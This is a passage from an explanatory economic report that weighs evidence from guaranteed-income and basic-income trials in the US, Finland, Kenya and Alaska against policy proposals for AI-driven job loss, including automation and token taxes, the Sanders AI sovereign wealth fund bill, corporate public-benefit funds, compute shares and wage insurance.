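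The money reduced work moderately. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate that recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 less a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and the whole household earned about $3,300 less. It was still well ahead:

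12 × ($1,000 − $50) − $3,300 = $8,100 a year

The estimated fall in employment is 2.2 percentage points using surveys alone, 6.6 using employers' records alone, and 3.9 using both. The final main survey had an exceptionally high response rate of 96 percent.

Supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use the security to find better jobs, retrain or start a business. Recipients took longer between jobs, 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8, but their next jobs were no better. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly increase. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and did not spend more time on childcare or looking for work.

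Recipients in the larger trial were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. They may have got used to the higher income, or the money may have mattered more during the pandemic, which overlapped with the first year. A one-year trial would have missed this change. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed some of the recipients thought that the small things they could now buy had transformed that year for them. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how they would have felt in a third year.

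### Benefits without conditions in Finland

The Finnish trial replaced unemployed people's minimum unemployment benefit with a basic income of about the same size. They no longer had to look for work to receive the money, and they kept it if they found a job.

Taking a job therefore paid much better. Under the ordinary rules, a person who started work at €2,000 a month lost an average of 65.5 percent of that to taxes and reduced benefits, and kept €690. With the basic income the loss was 42.5 percent, so the same person kept €1,150.

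Even so, *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found almost no effect on employment in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, whose average was 49 days, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but a benefit reform in January 2018 had changed the rules differently for the two groups, so the trial cannot show how much of this difference came from the basic income.

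Participants did not stop working when the state no longer required them to look for jobs, but a much larger financial reward for working hardly helped them find work. Many had been unemployed for a long time, and a third had no education beyond compulsory school. Hämäläinen, quoted in the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), concluded that for some of them neither bureaucracy nor financial incentives were the main obstacle to finding work.

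Near the end of the trial, recipients reported greater satisfaction with life and less depression and loneliness than the comparison group. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, and happier recipients may have been more willing to respond. In *Health effects of cash transfers*, Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho used prescription records, which avoid that problem, and found that use of psychiatric medicines fell by 8 to 11 percent.

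They attribute this mainly to money. Average income rose by 9 to 11 percent, because some old benefits overlapped with the new payment and people with jobs kept the full payment. Most participants also kept claiming unemployment benefits and so remained subject to the usual conditions, which made the trial a weaker test of unconditional income than its design suggests. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, reports that after the payments ended, recipients' lives largely returned to the same course as those of the comparison group.

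### Spending and prices in Kenyan villages

Neither of those trials gave money to enough people in one place to affect local shops. The charity GiveDirectly did so in rural Kenya, with one-time grants equal to about 15 percent of the local economy's yearly output. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) studied these grants across 653 villages.

In a trial in rural Kenya, each dollar given to households raised local output by about $2.60, with no fall in employment (Egger et al., 2019, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers: Experimental Evidence from Kenya*). Households that received nothing also gained, because recipients bought from their businesses. Prices rose by about 0.1 percent on average, probably because shops and workshops had spare capacity.

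GiveDirectly's basic income trial tests whether it matters how long people expect the payments to last. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares the villages after about two years. Recipients worked as much as people in villages without payments, but they did less wage work and more work in their own businesses. These businesses grew more where GiveDirectly had promised twelve years of payments than where it had promised two, although both groups had received the same amount by then. Villages that received the money as a lump sum did about as well as those with the twelve-year promise.

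An earlier trial of GiveDirectly's grants found that recipients ate and felt better. Verho and colleagues warn against applying such results to a country like Finland, where the welfare state already covers basic needs. A Kenyan farmer who uses a grant to open a shop may have lacked capital, whereas an office worker who has lost a job to AI may have savings and a degree but no customers.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

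Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays some of the returns to every resident, including children, as a dividend. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of states, such as Utah, Wyoming and Washington, whose average employment matched Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. They tracked both until 2014.

The share of Alaskans with a job differed from the comparison group's by only 0.1 percentage points. The share in part-time work was 1.8 points higher, mostly because more married women worked part-time. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time work, though others may have taken part-time jobs when they would otherwise not have worked.

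Studies of lottery winners had suggested that a dividend of this size would reduce the employment rate by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think that residents' extra spending created jobs that made up for much of this. Using estimates from other research, they put that effect at 1.0 point:

−1.7 + 1.0 = −0.7 points

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the full 1.7-point loss remains possible. Employment held up better in local services than in industries that sell to other states, as would be expected if local spending had helped. But the comparison states were a poor match for these industries taken separately.

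The study doesn't measure well-being, but it cites a 2017 survey in which 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and 20 percent said it had made none. An average household received about $3,900 a year, which helps but is too little to replace a wage.

### Fewer hours when jobs are scarce

Economists usually count a fall in working hours as a drawback of cash payments, and it is one when employers can't find enough staff. A nurse who gives up a shift may leave patients waiting, and the government loses the tax on her pay. But if ten other nurses want the shift, one of them will take it.

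Suppose 100 people in a town want a job, and a cash payment persuades 4 of them to stop looking. If the town has 100 jobs, employment falls to 96 and the town loses the output of 4 workers. If automation has left only 80 jobs, employers can still fill all of them, and the number of unemployed people falls from 20 to 16.

The payments could also change the number of jobs. Recipients spend the money, and extra spending has more effect on employment in an economy with idle workers. But employers with fewer applicants might have to raise wages, which would give them another reason to automate.

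People might also respond differently to the same payment when jobs are scarce. The American trial reduced work more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that Texans may have been more willing to leave a job because they expected to find another. If so, recipients would be less likely to leave their jobs in a weak labour market. But Texas also had lower living costs and less generous benefits, so the job market may explain little of the difference.

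### Funding, permanence and a payment to everyone

Recipients did not have to fund any of these payments through higher taxes. Non-profits paid the Americans, donors paid the Kenyans, and oil revenue originally paid for Alaska's fund. A country that paid everybody would need a source of funding, and if it raised taxes on wages, those taxes could reduce work more than the payments would. The Finnish trial left income tax unchanged, so a recipient who found a well-paid job still kept the full €560, which few proposals for a national basic income would allow.

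The American recipients also knew when their money would stop, and the organisers reminded them repeatedly in the final year. A 30-year-old who will lose the payment at 33 has good reason to stay employable. Recipients took more steps to find work as the end approached. A payment for life might lead more people to give up work, or more to train for several years. Alaska's dividend has no end date but is small. Kenya's twelve-year payments come closest to a long-term basic income, but they go to people with very few other sources of income.

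No trial has paid everyone in an economy where machines had caused a shortage of jobs, and researchers can't create those conditions for an experiment. The American recipients were spread too thinly over 19 counties to affect rents or wages. The Kenyan trials measured effects on prices and neighbours, but in places where people could start small businesses that faced little competition from software.

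These trials also did not replace a full wage. The American payments came on top of participants' earnings. If an average household in that trial had lost all its other income, the $12,000 a year would have left it with 40 percent of its previous income.

### A pilot for people who lost work to AI

The AI Dividend, a small US programme, gives cash to people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, including laid-off technology workers and beginners who can't find a first job. Two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began the payments in March 2026. The programme offers $1,000 a month for a year, according to a report quoted by BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes discussion of basic income. BIEN objects to the report's use of "basic income" because the payment goes only to a selected group.

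The organisers planned to start with 25 to 50 people and had $300,000, enough to pay 25 for a full year. They hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, by pressing AI companies to contribute.

They have not yet published any results, and a group this small could reveal only very large effects. Suppose researchers compared 50 recipients with 50 similar people, and half of the second group found work within a year. The recipients' rate would have to be about 20 percentage points higher or lower for the usual test to distinguish the difference from chance. Participants can also get training and mentoring, so if many find jobs, it will be hard to tell whether the cash, the training or their own determination was responsible.

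Eligibility would be harder to decide in a national version. A translator may know that her clients now use AI, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't prove that AI is the reason. Paying everyone who is out of work would avoid this problem but cost more.

### Purpose and standing

Many people object that cash payments can't replace what work provides besides money. The economist Michael Strain, quoted in OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), thinks it is better for people to contribute to society through work than to live on government payments. He would rather top up low wages. If automation eliminated someone's $40,000 job and the only other job paid $25,000, the government could pay the $15,000 difference. This keeps people in work only if lower-paid jobs are still available.

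The best evidence for the objection comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One group received a simple job, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received neither. Employment improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. When offered extra work without pay, 66 percent of the employed group were willing to do it. The refugees had very little else to do, so work may have mattered more to them than it would to people with more ways to spend their time.

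Recipients in the American trial also came to value work more than the comparison group did, and took a more negative view of people who don't work. This makes it unlikely that a few years of payments would destroy the wish to work, but it suggests that other recipients could think less of someone who lived on the payments.

Some evidence points the other way. Vivalt and colleagues conclude from recipients' choices that they highly value time away from work. In interviews with 81 recipients in Finland, many said the basic income had strengthened their sense of autonomy, and some had started volunteering or caring for relatives. Others felt under pressure to find a job, and the payment did not solve the problems of people who were already struggling. Helena Blomberg-Kroll, a professor at the University of Helsinki, thought the payment had mainly made active people more active.

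Losing a job is different from choosing to work less, and it may be different again when everyone nearby has lost theirs. In Marienthal in the 1930s, Jahoda and her colleagues found that unemployed people borrowed fewer library books than before, even though they had much more free time. But they were also desperately poor, so their behaviour doesn't show what a town would do with free time and a decent income.

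Cash can therefore give people the freedom to find a purpose, but they still have to find it themselves. A government could offer both cash and guaranteed jobs like those in present-day Marienthal, since a job may suit people who want an organised day and colleagues, while others would be happier with the money.

### Whether the money has to be new

The fourth step of the argument for new currencies is that existing money, taxes and welfare can't cope with the loss of wages. These trials don't support the claim about money. Payments in ordinary dollars raised recipients' spending on food, housing and much else, and most recipients who had jobs kept working. In the American trial, 348 participants had no bank account when they enrolled, so the organisers opened online accounts for them, which was much easier than persuading landlords and supermarkets to accept a new currency would be.

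A community can also use ordinary money to reward neglected work. Some Finnish recipients used their payments to support themselves while they volunteered or cared for relatives.

A payment large enough to live on would cost far more than any of these trials. The trials can't show whether a government could raise that money through taxes once wages had shrunk.

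## Taxes, public ownership, compute shares and wage insurance

When a machine replaces a worker, the government loses the tax on the worker's pay but may recover some of it by taxing the employer's profit. If an American earns $60,000 a year, the federal government receives about $14,200 in income tax and both halves of payroll tax. If AI then does the work for $20,000, the employer saves about $44,600, including its half of payroll tax, and the 21 percent corporate tax on that saving raises about $9,400.

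Existing taxes therefore recover about two-thirds of the lost revenue in this example. A 32 percent tax on the saving would recover all of it, and a 59 percent tax would also fund $12,000 a year for the former worker. Taxes could still raise enough once wages shrink, though these rates are high. The bigger problem is that the employer may not keep the saving as profit. If competitors force prices down, the saving goes to customers, and a tax on profits raises very little.

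### Taxes on capital, automation and AI use

Several recent tax proposals come from people who run AI companies or invest in them. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that suggests relying less on wage taxes. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes its list of alternatives: higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps taxes on automated labour. The paper gives no rates, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

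The investor Vinod Khosla would stop taxing the incomes of people who earn under $100,000 and raise the money from capital gains. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that people earning over $10 million a year pay 40 percent of all capital gains tax. The income tax cut would help workers whose pay had fallen, but not people with no pay at all. Revenue from capital gains is also unreliable. Owners owe the tax only when they sell, so they can put it off by borrowing against their shares instead, and their gains shrink when the market falls.

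A tax on automation would charge firms for replacing people. Falk and Tsoukalas favour one because each firm ignores the sales other firms lose when it lays off workers. Deciding what to tax is difficult. An insurer that dismisses 50 clerks and buys an AI system has clearly automated their work, but a start-up that never hired any clerks has replaced nobody. If only the insurer pays, the start-up can undercut it, and the clerks lose their jobs anyway.

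Removing an existing tax advantage for machines would be easier, because nobody would have to count automated tasks. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that taxes took more than a quarter of what American employers spent on labour, but only about 5 percent of the return on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. A firm may therefore buy a machine that is no cheaper than a worker before tax. Taxing the two more equally would discourage these purchases while leaving the most productive machines profitable.

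A "token tax" would apply to AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge per million tokens. A fixed tax per token would quickly become too large relative to the price as prices fell. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10, but 200 percent to a price of 50 cents.

A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a token tax of perhaps 3 percent. On $100 billion of revenue, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per American. But any token tax would apply equally to a student's question and to work that a dismissed clerk used to do. Companies that run a free model on their own computers would also pay nothing, because they would have no bill to tax.

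According to Tech Defused, Amodei suggested in June 2026 that taxes on companies and capital gains could fund a basic income if demand for labour fell permanently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves new taxes for unprecedented unemployment and recommends milder measures at 5 and 10 percent unemployment.

AI companies are much harder to tax for a country that has none of its own. If a Finnish firm replaces an accountant with an American AI service, Finland loses the tax on the accountant's pay, while the AI company's profit may be taxable in California or wherever it registers its patents. Finland can still tax the sale, as it does with value-added tax, because the customer can't easily move abroad. France introduced a 3 percent tax on some revenues of large digital companies in 2019. Most of the companies were American, and the United States threatened tariffs in response.

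### The Sanders bill

A public wealth fund is a state-owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to the public. Shareholders still receive dividends if a company moves, whereas a government may lose tax revenue. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) count this as an advantage of public ownership over a tax-funded basic income.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to create a sovereign wealth fund by taking half of every large American AI company. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. These companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, according to American Action Forum's *An End to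 AI Competition*.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the value of these shares at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5 percent of it each year:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person

This is about $86 a month, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the yearly amount as a monthly one. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year and require a fund about nine times as large.

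Even the $1,030 isn't guaranteed. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, but Congress would have to vote for the money each year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. The payment would also follow share prices. If the companies lost half their value, it would fall to about $515. The public would bear half of such losses because it would own half the shares, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear them, not the federal government. The bill does forbid using the fund for bailouts.

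A big advantage of tying payments to share prices is that the fund grows if AI companies make enormous profits by replacing workers, which is when more people need it. But AI could also replace many workers without making its developers rich. If competition made AI very cheap, the gains would go to the businesses that use it and to their customers, and a fund holding only AI companies would earn little.

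The fund would also need cash. Reason points out that most businesses people usually think of as AI companies aren't profitable yet, and a company without profits seldom pays dividends. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion and need another $280 billion.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) doubts that the fund could find this money, because it reads the bill as prohibiting share sales. The bill provides only that no payment "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, which seems to let the managers sell if they choose. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, expect regular sales and think a fund this large could sell shares without losing influence over the companies. But if it sold 4 percent of its shares every year to raise the missing $280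 billion, its half of each company would shrink to about a third within ten years.

### Dilution and investment

The new shares would halve the value of existing ones. Axios objects that pension savers own some of these companies, so the government would be taking from the people it wants to help. Most of these savers would probably still gain. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If AI shares were spread the same way and Americans owned all of them, the other nine-tenths would lose an average of about $1,600 each. Each person's equal portion of the fund would be worth about $20,600, although they couldn't sell it.

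A better objection concerns new investment. Whenever a company issued more shares after the first transfer, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, half owned by the government, sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $11 billion.

| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
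|---|---|---|
| Government | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Original private shareholders | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| New private shareholders | – | $1 billion |

The original shareholders have lost half a billion dollars on an investment that broke even. The data centre would have to be worth $2 billion for them to avoid a loss, so they would reject many useful projects. A company that paid for the data centre out of its profits would avoid this problem, because the government would bear half the cost as a shareholder. The rule would therefore harm young companies most, because they still depend on selling shares.

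Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and a private share sale in November. If the Sanders rule had already applied, Anthropic would have had to give the government new shares worth about as much. By the table's arithmetic, that would have cost existing private shareholders about $58 billion. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it may well need to raise more money.

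The rules would also affect future companies, since each would owe half its shares once its AI receipts passed $200 million. Investors would consider this before funding a start-up. A founder could move a company abroad early, although the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes rules that would still apply if the company kept most of the same shareholders or was still managed from the United States. A company that started in Canada would be much harder to bring under the rules.

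### The government as owner and regulator

Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money from them. A commission of seven people, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Reason objects that a business acting against its own interests can hardly stay profitable, so the fund would fail too.

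Sanders could reply that he would accept a smaller fund in return for slower and safer AI. But once voters received a yearly cheque from AI profits, politicians would have a reason not to slow AI down. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, makes a similar point about the government's neutrality, noting that it buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

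Supporters often cite the funds of Norway and Alaska as models. The Cato Institute (2026) replies that those governments already owned or controlled the oil and minerals, whereas AI companies belong to private shareholders. Sanders argues that the public has a claim because companies trained the models on people's books, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half, or why robot makers should be included.

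Another argument for ownership is that it might last longer than a benefit. People whose labour nobody needs can't defend a basic income by going on strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries have long paid large sums to elderly and disabled people. A public fund wouldn't fully remove the risk, since a government that could abolish a basic income could also stop the fund's payments. Giving people shares in their own names would be more secure, though some would probably sell them if the law allowed it.

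Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The idea of public stakes has wider support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose the voluntary arrangement Trump and Altman have discussed. They expect it to give the public non-voting shares on terms a later administration could cancel.

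### OpenAI's and Anthropic's funds

OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, but unlike the Sanders bill, it would invest in a wide range of firms that use AI as well as those that develop it. This is sensible, since nobody knows which of them will earn the profits. The paper does not specify who would pay for the fund. Gardels describes an earlier idea of Altman's, a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of a large company's market value, payable in shares. The companies in Sanders's estimate are together worth about $14 trillion, so the tax would bring in $350 billion of shares in the first year. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own half of each company after about 27 years. Investors would have much longer to adjust than under the Sanders bill, but people who lost their jobs in the first few years would receive very little.

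In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced its own fund and committed 5 percent of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. The fund and earlier pledges by the founders and employees would together put about 20 percent of the company's shares toward public purposes, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

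For every trillion dollars that Anthropic is worth, 5 percent of its shares are worth $50 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year to all Americans, each would get about $7. The fund could do much more by choosing its recipients, since the same $2.5 billion could give 250,000 people who had lost their jobs $10,000 each.

But nobody outside the company has a right to the money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic would wholly own the fund and had not said, when it announced the plan, who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. This makes the fund closer to corporate philanthropy than to public ownership, though it could still pay for useful experiments before Congress agrees on a policy.

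### A slice of GPT-7

In 2024 Altman suggested giving people computing capacity instead of money. Everyone would receive a share of the compute that runs a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He still saw benefits in a basic income then, but by April 2026 he had told the head of *The Atlantic* that he no longer believed in it as strongly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now wanted collective ownership, which could be "in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

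Someone with a slice of compute could in principle pay other people with it, but it would make poor money. People can't save it, because an unused hour of capacity is lost. Prices set in compute would have to change constantly as AI became cheaper. A landlord might accept it as payment, but only after checking what it would sell for in dollars that day.

Fortune (2026) reports that Altman himself expects AI to become a utility like water or electricity in a "forever deflationary world". Suppose each person receives 1,000 units of compute a month at a price of $1 each, and the price halves every year. After five years the share is worth about $31 a month, down from $1,000. It can still do as much computing as before, but it covers much less of the rent, which hasn't fallen to match.

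The result is different if people receive a fixed fraction of all capacity. If capacity doubles each year while the price halves, each person has 32,000 units after five years, and they are still worth $1,000. The value of such a share depends on total spending:

value per person = public's fraction × total spending on compute / number of people

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Americans received all of that capacity and resold it at cost, they would get about $118 each per year. A 10 percent share would bring them about $12 each. They could sell it easily for now, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

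A fixed fraction of compute could become much more valuable if AI took over most work. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's invented economy, wages were 100 and income from compute was 9,900. A public that owned a tenth of the compute would receive 990, nearly ten times total wages. Compute shares therefore make more sense as ownership than as money.

Most people would probably sell their compute to the same few companies, which would in effect pay them a dividend. Shares in those companies would provide a similar income more simply. The best reason to hand out compute itself is that people with a guaranteed share could still use powerful AI if companies or governments rationed it. However, Weeks warns that private safety nets could make people dependent on corporations. A slice of GPT-7 would be worth little if OpenAI could change the terms or stop running the model.

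### Wage insurance

None of these shares would do much for a 55-year-old translator who lost a $60,000 job last month and has an offer of $40,000. Wage insurance would pay her part of the difference, usually for a limited time. If it paid half, she would receive $10,000 a year. Paying a million people that much would cost $10 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the payout Sanders proposes.

The United States has offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If their new job paid less than $50,000, the programme covered half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, mainly because they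 had spent less time unemployed. Hyman, Kovak and Leive conclude that the programme paid for itself.

An earlier Canadian trial was less successful. It offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of any loss in earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks (Howard Bloom and colleagues, 1999, *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers*). The offer raised full-time employment slightly and hardly reduced claims for unemployment benefit. Many workers received nothing because they didn't find a job in time or didn't take a pay cut.

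Like Strain's wage top-ups, wage insurance works only if there are jobs to take. If 100 people compete for 20 vacancies, the insurance may change who gets the jobs without creating more of them. Two years is also short, given that the Pennsylvania workers' losses lasted more than five. Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

### Unemployment insurance and payments to employers

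Unemployment insurance, which is already law, covers people without a new job. In most American states it lasts at most 26 weeks and requires recent earnings. Longer job searches are one of the few effects that Kaymak and others have found in occupations exposed to AI, so extending the benefit seems reasonable even now, though it may lead some people to search less urgently. Congress could also make new graduates eligible.

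Anthropic's framework includes wage insurance, training grants and incentives to keep workers in its scenario of 5 percent unemployment. At 10 percent, its priorities are wider unemployment insurance, help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. OpenAI's paper includes wage-linked payments to companies that keep and train their staff, according to The Decoder.

When governments pay employers to keep workers, most of the money goes to jobs that employers would have kept anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 employees plans to dismiss ten. The government offers $3,000 for each person who stays, and this saves four jobs. The firm collects $282,000 for its 94 remaining employees, or $70,500 for each job saved. In the payroll records, AI appears to have affected hiring more than dismissals so far. A subsidy for existing staff could make it even harder for young applicants to get hired,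 while a payment for each new trainee would help them directly.

### Which measures need mass job loss

These measures differ a great deal in how many jobs AI would have to eliminate before they were worth their cost.

| Measure | Useful without mass job loss? | Useful if most wages disappeared? | US status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Yes | No, it needs new jobs | Trade programme closed to new groups in 2022; wider version proposed |
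| Longer, wider unemployment insurance | Yes | Only for a time | Basic insurance is law; expansion proposed |
| Incentives to keep staff | Possibly, if well targeted | Hardly | Proposed |
| More equal taxes on labour and machines | Yes | Yes, if they raise enough | Both taxes exist; changes proposed |
| Automation or token tax | Doubtful | Possibly | Proposed |
| Sanders's wealth fund | As redistribution, at a cost to investment | Yes, if AI companies keep the profits | Bill without a vote |
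| Anthropic's fund | Yes, on a small scale | Too small by itself | Company plan, not law |
| Compute shares | Mainly for access to AI | Yes, as a fixed fraction | An idea without a detailed plan |

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. This is convincing for wage and unemployment insurance, which cost little if few people need them. It is less convincing for taking half of every AI company, which would damage investment at once even if the job losses never came.

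A government could also decide in advance to introduce the larger measures when conditions get bad enough, much as Anthropic suggests. This would avoid a long argument in Congress during a crisis. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger on its own. It was 4.0 percent in November, lower than in even Anthropic's mildest scenario, although young people were already finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations. The rate could also stay low while the labour share collapsed, as in Restrepo's model. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch pay and the labour share, and a rule based on those would introduce the measures when workers lost income, even if they kept their jobs.
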